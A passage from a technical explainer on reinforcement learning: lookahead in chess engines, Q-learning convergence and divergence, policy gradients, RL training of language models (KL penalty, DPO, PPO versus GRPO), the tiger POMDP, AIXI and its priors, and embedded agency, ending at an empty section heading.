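*Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas, 2024) tests the idea by adding a layer of lookahead to existing chess engines without changing them. For every legal move, the program uses one engine to predict the opponent's reply and another to evaluate the resulting position. Predicting the reply turns chess into a problem with a single decision maker, for which the Newton argument is more reliable. A simpler "half-step" version evaluates the position after each legal move, without predicting a reply. In each match, the program played against the same engine that supplied its evaluations.

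| Engine | Added lookahead | Score against the engine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 0.5 seconds per move | One step | 8–2 |
| Stockfish, 2 seconds | One step | 5.5–4.5 |
| Stockfish, 5 seconds | One step | 10–10 |
| Stockfish, 0.5 seconds | Half step | 6.5–3.5 |
| DeepMind network, 136 million parameters | Half step | 7–3 |
| DeepMind network, 270 million parameters | Half step | 7.5–2.5 |

Lookahead clearly helped the weaker engines, but Stockfish at 5 seconds per move already plays almost perfectly, so it had little room to improve. The program with lookahead also used far more computation than its opponent, so the matches do not isolate the effect of an exact first step. It needs about two engine calls for each legal move, or about 60 in a position with 30 moves, while its opponent had only the resources for evaluating one move. Gundawar and colleagues argue that half a move of extra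 depth cannot explain the gains, since strong engines already look more than 20 moves ahead, and they suspect that the exact first step is responsible. A match against Stockfish with the same total computation would test this.

Ruoss and colleagues trained the DeepMind networks to choose moves without any search, and the networks reached the level of a strong grandmaster against humans, so the weakness of AlphaZero's network on its own is not a general limit on what training can achieve. But lookahead improved the DeepMind networks as well. Over the two matches, the versions with lookahead won 11 games, lost 2 and drew 7. Between equal players, a result that one-sided would have only about a 1% chance. Stockfish played the opening moves and the endgames in both matches, so the result applies to the middle of the game.

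Credit for AlphaZero's play is also hard to divide between training and lookahead, because its training uses search to find better moves. The ship example is a reason to doubt any general ranking of the two, since one-step lookahead is close to optimal from a guess of 1 but useless from a guess of 0. There is good support for the narrower claim that lookahead can improve play considerably once training has produced a reasonable estimate. TD-Gammon cannot search far ahead, so it depends more on the quality of its estimate or of the policy it rolls out.

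### Lookahead with a wrong model

Every form of lookahead needs a model that predicts the result of each action. In chess, the fixed rules provide most of this model, but the opponent's reply is less certain. Gundawar and colleagues found that their program needs a strong engine to predict it, because a weak one can miss the reply that refutes a disastrous move, making the move look good. Bertsekas notes that people often call methods that learn from a simulator "model-free", although the simulator contains a model.

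Lookahead adapts well when the system changes and the agent knows how it changed. Suppose the ship's rudder becomes three times as strong, so that $x' = x + 3u$. The old policy, $-0.618x$, overshoots at every step and has a cost of $5.11x^2$. Rollout, using the new equation and the old policy as its base, lowers the cost to $1.107x^2$ without any retraining, compared with a new optimum of $1.101x^2$.

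But this calculation uses the rudder's new strength. Bertsekas assumes for such examples that the controller learns of a change almost instantly, and he sets aside how this happens. Lookahead corrects errors in the value estimate but not in the model it uses. A captain who still believes that $x' = x + u$, and who has a perfect value estimate for the old ship, will choose $-0.618x$ however many steps the lookahead covers.

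## How can an agent learn to act well without knowing the rules of its world?

The methods described so far need the transition probabilities, or a simulator that contains them. Suppose the factory owner does not know how often machines wear out. The Bellman equation still holds, but the owner cannot calculate the average on its right-hand side. *Temporal-difference learning* replaces that average with one observed step, which the owner can get by running the machine for a week and seeing what happens.

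### Learning from single steps

Take an agent that follows a fixed policy and keeps a table of estimates $V(s)$. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, it changes one entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The sum $r + \gamma V(s')$ is a second estimate of the same value, made one step later and including one real reward. The bracketed term is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the two estimates. The *step size* η, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap the agent closes. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another *bootstrapping*.

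The rule evaluates a policy but does not improve it. To choose an action from $V$, the agent would have to know where each action leads. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, avoided this problem with *Q-learning*, which keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose the owner's estimates are 15 for repairing a worn machine and 20 for running a good one, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The owner repairs the machine, earns 0 and has a good machine the next week. From this result, the owner calculates a value of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 for the repair. This is 3 more than the old estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to 15.3. The true value is 24.83. The repair estimate will approach it only as the estimate for running a good machine, which is also too low, rises toward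 27.59.

A repair always has the same result, but a good machine that runs for a week may stay good or wear out. Even if every estimate is already correct, the week's result implies a value of 28.83 if the machine stays good and 26.34 if it wears out. The true value, 27.59, is the average of the two.

Single steps are right on average only because Q-learning works with action values. In the Bellman equation for $V$, the agent takes the maximum of several averages, so it needs the averages first. For action values the order is reversed:

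$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big]$$

The maximum is now inside the average, so one observed step gives an unbiased sample of the right-hand side. Ok and colleagues use this form to show that Q-learning is a sampled version of value iteration, just as stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random sample, is a sampled version of ordinary gradient descent.

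### When the estimates converge

Watkins's thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values. As he recalls in *Turing Award 2025*, Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1. Their joint paper of 1992 did. With finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1, the table converges to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes satisfy

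$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets the estimates move far enough to correct any initial error. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on add up to only 1.64, so a bad initial estimate might never be corrected. The second condition makes the random errors shrink toward zero. With a constant step of 0.1, each week with a good machine would keep moving even a correct estimate by about 0.12. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

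Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved a version of this theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He gives examples of published convergence proofs that turned out to be wrong. His agent learns from one unbroken run under a fixed policy, with step sizes of $1/(t+2)^{\nu}$ for ν between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit on ν comes from his method of proof.

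The fixed policy can be bad. An owner who tosses a coin every week to decide whether to repair a worn machine will still learn the values of the best policy. This is *off-policy* learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from the behaviour of another. *On-policy* learning evaluates the policy that produces the data.

An owner who always takes the action that currently looks best may never learn that repairing a worn machine is better than running it. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the owner happens to run the first worn machine. The estimate for running it rises to 0.2, the estimate for repair stays at 0, and the owner runs the worn machine forever. The usual remedy is to take a random action in some fraction of steps. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* reports 100 runs for each of several fractions on a grid with obstacles. No run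 found the correct value of every state in the time allowed when half or fewer of the actions were random, but 76 runs did when three quarters were random, and all 100 did when nine tenths were. However, the value of the starting square converged faster with less exploration. A program that first mapped the whole grid and then planned a route was about 250 times faster than the quickest reliable version of Q-learning, so it can be better to learn the model first in a small world without chance.

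### Why approximation can make the values diverge

When there are too many states for a table, as with the 50 different machines, the agent computes its estimates from a formula with adjustable weights. An update in one state then also changes the estimates for other states, so the convergence proof may no longer apply, even in a tiny problem.

Suppose the formula has one weight $w$, and gives the first of two states the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. An update at the first state gives

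$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(0 + 2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

If γ is above 1/2, the factor in brackets is above 1. The update raises the first state's value toward that of the second, but it also raises the second state's value by twice as much, so the target keeps moving away. In his University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture slides, Josiah Hanna uses $w = 10$, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. The first update raises the weight to 10.98, and after 100 updates it is about 115,000.

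If the run ends after the second state and the agent updates there too, the target for that update is 0, and the update multiplies $w$ by 0.6. A trip through both states then multiplies $w$ by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so repeated trips shrink the weight toward zero. One update at the second state can offset five at the first, but not six. An agent that follows its own policy visits the second state every time it leaves the first, but data from another source may not include the second state often enough.

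Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad* because it can make learning diverge. Leemon Baird published a six-state example of this divergence in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain the success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned on-policy, from its own games. The survey also says that any two of the three are safe together, which is too strong a claim for neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper gives the standard convergence proof for on-policy learning, but the proof covers only values that are weighted sums of fixed features, and the paper warns about nonlinear functions.

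*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the deep Q-network, the program that learned to play Atari games from the screen, has all three parts of the triad. It usually works anyway, partly because it computes its targets with an older copy of the network, called the *target network*. In the two-state example, a target network would only slow the growth, because the weight would settle at 1.98 times its old value between copies and grow by the same factor again after each new copy. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable method for weighted sums of features that combines a target network with truncation, which caps the estimates. The method's remaining error depends on how well the features can represent the values.

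Q-learning can also remain stable without such changes if the agent explores suitably. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) studied an agent that gives every action some chance of being chosen and favours those with higher estimates, but less sharply as the weights grow. Building on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, they proved that the weights eventually stay within a bounded region. They also proved that in the tabular case the estimates converge to the optimal values. Their result for approximation does not guarantee a good policy, because bounded weights can still be wrong.

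### Raising expected reward directly

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, without using the Bellman equation. The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent tries out the policy, estimates how changing $\theta$ would affect the expected reward, and moves $\theta$ in the direction that increases expected reward.

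This seems to require knowing how the world responds, but it doesn't. The logarithm of the probability of a whole run is a sum of terms for the agent's choices and terms for the world's responses. Only the first kind depends on θ, so the world's terms drop out of the derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

where $G$ is the total reward of the run. The agent makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the reward that the run earned.

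The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose the owner of a worn machine chooses once whether to repair it, with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of repairing, and never repairs it again. With γ = 0.9, repairing is worth 21.27 and running is worth 20. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for repairing and $-p$ for running. At $p = 0.5$, the estimate of the slope is +10.64 after a repair and −10 otherwise. The true slope is their average, 0.32, so the owner would need thousands of trials to be reasonably sure even of its sign.

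Subtracting a *baseline* from the reward solves much of this problem. If the owner subtracts the average reward of 20.64, both choices give an estimate of exactly 0.32. In real runs, later events also add noise, so some noise remains. A baseline that does not depend on the action never changes the average of the estimate, because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1 and their derivatives cancel. The natural baseline is the value function, since $V(s)$ is the average reward from state $s$. The amount by which an action does better than $V(s)$ is its *advantage*, and a learned value function used as a baseline is a *critic*.

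Unlike policy iteration, policy gradient methods can stop at a policy that is not the best. Even with an exact gradient, the agent may reach a policy that no small change improves. Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice in a row and cannot remember its first choice. Two As earn 1, two Bs earn 2, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent picks B with probability $p$ each time, its expected reward is $(1-p)^2 + 2p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 1/3$. An agent that starts at $p = 0.3$ therefore learns to choose A every time and earns 1. If the state included the first choice, policy iteration would first find that the agent should choose B after B, and then that it should start with B.

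The slope also becomes very small for actions that the policy rarely takes. In the owner's problem it is $1.27\,p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.0013 for an owner who repairs once in a thousand times, while policy iteration would switch to repair immediately.

### Writing text as a decision process

A language model is already a random policy. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. A program that also runs commands or searches the web receives text it did not write, so its transitions again involve chance and unknown rules.

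The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer or a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores it. Developers commonly set γ to 1 because every answer has a limited length. They can also treat the whole answer as a single action, which gives a decision process with one step and an enormous number of possible actions.

Reinforcement learning on a language model can't store the values in a table, because a model that writes 1,000-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers to each prompt. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), policy-gradient methods, with or without a critic, dominate in practice, partly because the model is already a policy. Methods based on Q-learning need more adaptation, though some have convergence guarantees.

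Many developers also subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a *reference model*, usually a copy from before this stage of training. One reason is that a scoring model is reliable only for text similar to what its own training covered. For an answer $y$ with reward $R(y)$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \Big]$$

The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly to penalize the difference.

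### The soft Bellman equation

The logarithm for an answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the penalty can be charged token by token. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, Q(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} \Big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action value, computed from this $V$. The maximum is over probabilities, because the penalty makes it costly to put everything on one action. To solve it, define

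$$Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

The sum to be maximised then equals $\beta \log Z(s)$ minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and its value satisfies the *soft Bellman equation*:

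$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The right side approaches the largest $Q(s,a)$ among the actions that the reference model might take as β goes to zero, and the reference model's average of $Q(s,a)$ as β grows. Raising the later values never lowers the result, and raising all of them by $d$ raises it by γ$d$. The soft Bellman operator is therefore monotone and, if γ is below 1, a contraction, so the equation still has a unique solution. If γ = 1 and the answer has limited length, one can compute the values backwards from the end of the answer.

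Suppose the reference model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and only the second earns a reward, which is 1. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739, so the second answer's probability rises to 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of the rewarded answer | Expected reward less penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.159 |
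| 0.5 | 45% | 0.247 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.770 |

An optimal model with β = 0.5 gives the unrewarded answer more than half the time because the training objective also favors staying close to the reference model.

The result is the same whether the action is a token or the whole answer. Suppose the rewarded answer has two tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and then 0.5. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the first to 51% and the second to 88%, for a product of 45% again. In general, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by $e^{[V(s')-V(s)]/\beta}$, and the intermediate values cancel over a whole answer.

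The formula also gives zero probability to any answer that the reference model never gives, whatever its reward. If the reference model gives the rewarded answer once in a million times, the penalised optimum gives it about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05. Even then, the model would still have to produce the answer during training before training could reinforce it.

Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward that would make a given model optimal:

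$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this to fit a model directly to people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor an explicit reinforcement learning phase.

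### Which methods still learn a value function

The first language models trained on human feedback mostly used *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much an update can change the probability of each action. Its critic was typically a copy of the language model that output a number instead of a token. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, often dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 before that division, and each of the others has −0.25.

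Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the group's average reward is an estimate of the prompt's value. GRPO therefore has no learned value function but still has a sampled value for the first state. It has no values for later states, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or to the mistake that made the answer wrong. The model also learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. For example, if a model solves a problem 10% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer.

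After the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, developers of open models largely abandoned critics, but in 2026 several groups returned to them.

| Method | Learned value function | Baseline for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Critic's prediction from the text so far |
| GRPO | No | Average of the group |
| RLOO | No | Average of the other answers in the group |
| SAO | Yes | Critic's prediction, with one answer per prompt |
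| Tether | Yes | Mixture of critic's prediction and group average |

One reason for the return is the length of the tasks. A program that repairs software may take minutes on one attempt and hours on the next, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Meanwhile the model changes, so the finished attempts come from an outdated policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAO, which trains on each attempt as soon as it ends and uses a critic for the baseline. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same protection against outdated data. Developers used SAO to train the open model GLM-5.2. SAO's stated objective has no reference-model penalty, and instead ignores tokens whose probability has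 changed too much since the model produced them. This limits single updates but not how far the model can move in total.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, while GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. On computer terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. One version of PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computing time than PPO.

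Wei and colleagues explain this by the difference between noise and bias. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise in GRPO's estimates. PPO has less noise to begin with, but when it bootstraps from an inaccurate critic, its updates point in a slightly wrong direction, which more data does not correct. This fits the finding that the versions of PPO that relied least on bootstrapping held up best with large batches. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting. The critics received information hidden from the model, such as the reference solution or the grading tests, so the comparison is too favourable to PPO for developers who lack such information.

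Venkatraman and colleagues found that this hidden information improved the critic-based method in all four of their experiments, most in Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid. Without the hidden information, the critic did slightly worse than the group average on one task, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. Their second method, Tether, gives the critic more weight when its predictions are accurate. *EVPO* (2026) similarly tests whether the critic helps or hurts by measuring how much of the variation in rewards the critic explains.

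In theory, a critic's main advantage is that it can tell good steps from bad ones within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO's critics often distinguish between answers but miss changes in value within one answer. Critics also need training before they are useful, and Hou and colleagues found that extensive pretraining was essential for theirs.

The critics in SAO, in Wei and colleagues' comparison and in *Le Critique* all learn to predict the final reward directly, without using their own later predictions as targets. Their training therefore lacks the bootstrapping that makes the weight grow in the two-state example. It also doesn't use the Bellman equation, although the critics estimate the value in that equation.

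## What is optimal for an agent that is uncertain about its world or part of it?

Q-learning relies on some random actions to discover what works, but each one sacrifices some expected reward, and the learning rule doesn't determine how many are worthwhile. Dynamic programming can determine this number if the state includes the agent's uncertainty about its world.

### Replacing a hidden state with a belief

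Suppose the factory owner cannot see whether the machine is worn, only whether this week's parts are faulty. This week's parts are not an adequate state, because last week's parts are also evidence about the machine. A *partially observable Markov decision process* extends the Markov decision process to such problems by adding the probability $p(o \mid s',a)$ of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

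The whole history of actions and observations would be an adequate state, but it grows at every step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the standard replacement, a *belief* $b$ that gives each state a probability. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{p(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{p(o \mid b,a)}$$

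The denominator is the overall probability of the observation. The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the current state, so it is itself a Markov state, and the Bellman equation applies to it:

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\, \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o p(o \mid b,a)\,V(b') \Big]$$

Kaelbling and colleagues note that if the model is correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the first sum is the true expected reward. The agent is then not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, although the sum seems to do this.

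### The tiger problem

An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

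At even odds, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one report the agent is 85% sure, and opening the other door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two agreeing reports raise the probability to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.970$$

and opening is then worth 6.7.

Backward induction gives the value of listening. On the last step, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure. Suppose two steps remain and the agent is 85% sure. A further report agrees with the first with probability 0.745, and opening a door is then worth 6.68. Otherwise the agent listens again, at a value of −1. Listening with two steps left is therefore worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 3.72. With three steps left and even odds, it is worth −1 + 3.72 = 2.72.

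The first report cannot change the next action, since the agent will listen again whatever it hears. The agent still gives up some reward to get the first report, because the second would be useless without it. The reward function has no term for information, and the agent needs no separate curiosity goal.

Over an infinite horizon with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports. An agent that plays only once, without discounting, should wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2 on average after subtracting the penalties for listening, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. In the repeated problem, listening also delays the next prize, so a lead of two earns more per step. If each report is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five.

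Free information never lowers the expected value for an agent whose model is correct. The value of any fixed plan is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. $V$ is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it convex. A report replaces the old belief with one of several new ones, whose average is the old belief. Because $V$ is convex, its average after the report is at least its value before.

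Finding the best plan is much harder when the agent can't see the state. In the tiger problem, a four-step plan contains 15 decisions, one for each possible sequence of reports, and each decision has three options, which makes about 14 million plans. Few of them are useful, meaning best for some belief. Of the 27 two-step plans, only five are. But Kaelbling and colleagues note that an algorithm guaranteed to find each round's useful plans quickly, relative to how many there are, would prove that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, which few computer scientists expect. Over an infinite horizon, the value function may have infinitely many pieces, in which case the agent has to use an approximation.

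### Acting and experimenting at once

Unknown transition probabilities fit the same framework as a hidden part of the state that never changes. Suppose the owner of a worn machine thinks there is a 10% chance that a repaired machine wears out with probability 1/2 each week, as before, and a 90% chance that it always wears out after one week. The average probability of wear is 95%. If the owner plans with that average, repairing the machine is worth at most 19.9 and continuing to run it worn is worth 20, so the owner never repairs it and never learns which probability is right.

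An owner who plans with the belief tries one repair. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 the machine survives its first week, which proves that repairs can last. Otherwise the owner stops repairing. The trial is worth

$$0.9\,\big[\,4 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 27.59 + 0.95 \times 20)\,\big] \approx 20.11$$

so it pays, even though it loses a little 95% of the time.

Control engineers call a problem *dual control* when each action both steers the system and reveals how it responds, as when a sailor turns a ship's unfamiliar rudder. In reinforcement learning, a problem whose state combines the visible state with a belief about the rules is a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process. Its optimal policy experiments exactly as much as is worthwhile given the initial belief, or *prior*.

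If the owner's initial probability that repairs can last is below about 6.5%, the trial is not worth its cost. An owner who starts at 5% therefore runs the worn machine forever, even if repairs would have lasted. This policy is optimal given the owner's belief, but it loses 4.83 in the real factory.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter took this approach to its limit with AIXI, an ideal agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer program can generate. At step $k$ it chooses

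$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs that fit its experience, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. In the formula, $U$ is a universal computer, and each program $q$ is a possible environment, which receives actions and returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum covers every program that would have produced exactly this history. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple environments count for more. The bracket adds the rewards up to the horizon $m$. The alternating maxima and sums are backward induction, with the whole history as the state.

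According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent receives more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Other agents can receive more in particular environments. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call AIXI's optimality fairly trivial, since it is essentially the definition of AIXI.

No program can compute AIXI's actions. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider a weaker requirement, which lets a program revise its answer any number of times if it eventually settles on the right one. AIXI does not meet even this requirement, but a version that comes within a fixed margin of the optimum does, however small the margin. This version is still far from practical. According to *From AGI to ASI*, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains.

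### How much depends on the prior

The weights depend on the choice of the universal computer $U$, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the computer adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice does matter for AIXI.

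Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior* from any computable policy π, however poor. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and add one environment to the usual mixture. This environment behaves like the mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They choose the weights so that the agent gives this environment probability 1/(1 + ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. Following π never changes that probability, because both environments assign the same probabilities to the agent's observations. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as it expects a value above ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation will end all reward, and only a deviation could show that it is wrong.

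Suppose π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π is right a third of the time, while an agent that tosses a coin is right half the time. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. But an agent's actions determine what it observes, and AIXI is only guaranteed to learn the value of the actions it takes. The owner who starts with a probability of 5% makes the same kind of mistake.

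Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural, but they found no good way to rule it out. Requiring that the computer behind the prior can imitate an ordinary one with a short translation program does not exclude it, because seven bits are enough for ε = 0.01. The translation in the other direction is also short if π is simple. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because its score on the measure that Hutter and Shane Legg derived from it depends on the same choice of computer. They also prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal* in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, for any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy more reward than the rival.

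More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent doing this eventually acts optimally in any environment that a program with random inputs can generate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that an agent can also come within a fixed margin of the optimum without a model of the environment, by predicting its own returns as Q-learning does. The proof requires the prior to give the truth a positive probability.

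Eventual optimality is a weak standard, though, because it ignores the damage an agent does before it becomes optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are probably extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can even meet a version of the standard by entering a trap, because a simple policy is optimal in a place with no escape and little reward.

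### An agent inside its world

AIXI's formula treats the environment as a function that receives actions and returns observations. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to playing a video game, where the player is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. A robot, by contrast, is a smaller part of the world it acts on and is made of the same materials, and its actions can damage or alter the robot itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent *embedded*.

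The first difficulty is that a Bayesian agent learns by ruling out hypotheses, so one of them has to be true, but an embedded agent is too small to store even one complete description of the world that contains it. Prediction may still work when every hypothesis is false, because a Bayesian mixture does almost as well as any predictor in it. For example, a predictor with an initial weight of 1/1000 can outperform the mixture by at most about 10 bits in total. But the known guarantees about AIXI's actions all assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

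The second difficulty is with the maximum in the Bellman equation, which compares the results of every available action, including those the agent will not take. An agent that models itself as part of the world may be able to work out which action it will take. It then assigns the other actions probability zero, so the expected reward given any of them is 0/0, which is undefined.

Logical reasoning about these actions can also go wrong. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and has access to its own code and the rules. It searches for a proof that one choice pays a certain amount and the other pays less. If it finds a proof that favours $5, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Let P be the statement "taking $5 pays $5, and taking $10 pays $0". If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes $5. Then P is true, because "if the program takes $10, it gets $0" has a false condition, which makes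 it true in logic. The program can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which the program can prove this implication is itself provable. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of P and takes $5.

This program is artificial, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example depends on its default choice of $10. More broadly, they argue that an agent can wrongly rate an action as bad, avoid it, and so never receive the evidence that would correct the mistake. The dogmatic prior has the same effect on an agent that is not part of its world.

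Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. In a world where every observation copies the last action, they proved that some sequence of actions keeps this agent from ever learning the rule. The proof uses the worst possible actions, which the agent might never choose. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 removes the failure in any deterministic world.

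Wyeth and Hutter favour another approach, which gives the agent a *reflective oracle*. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device, and answers at random where any definite answer would create a paradox. The agent can then include itself, and others like it, among its hypotheses. The agent still needs unlimited computation, so the approach deals with self-reference but not with the agent's small size.

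### Which reward function judges the future?

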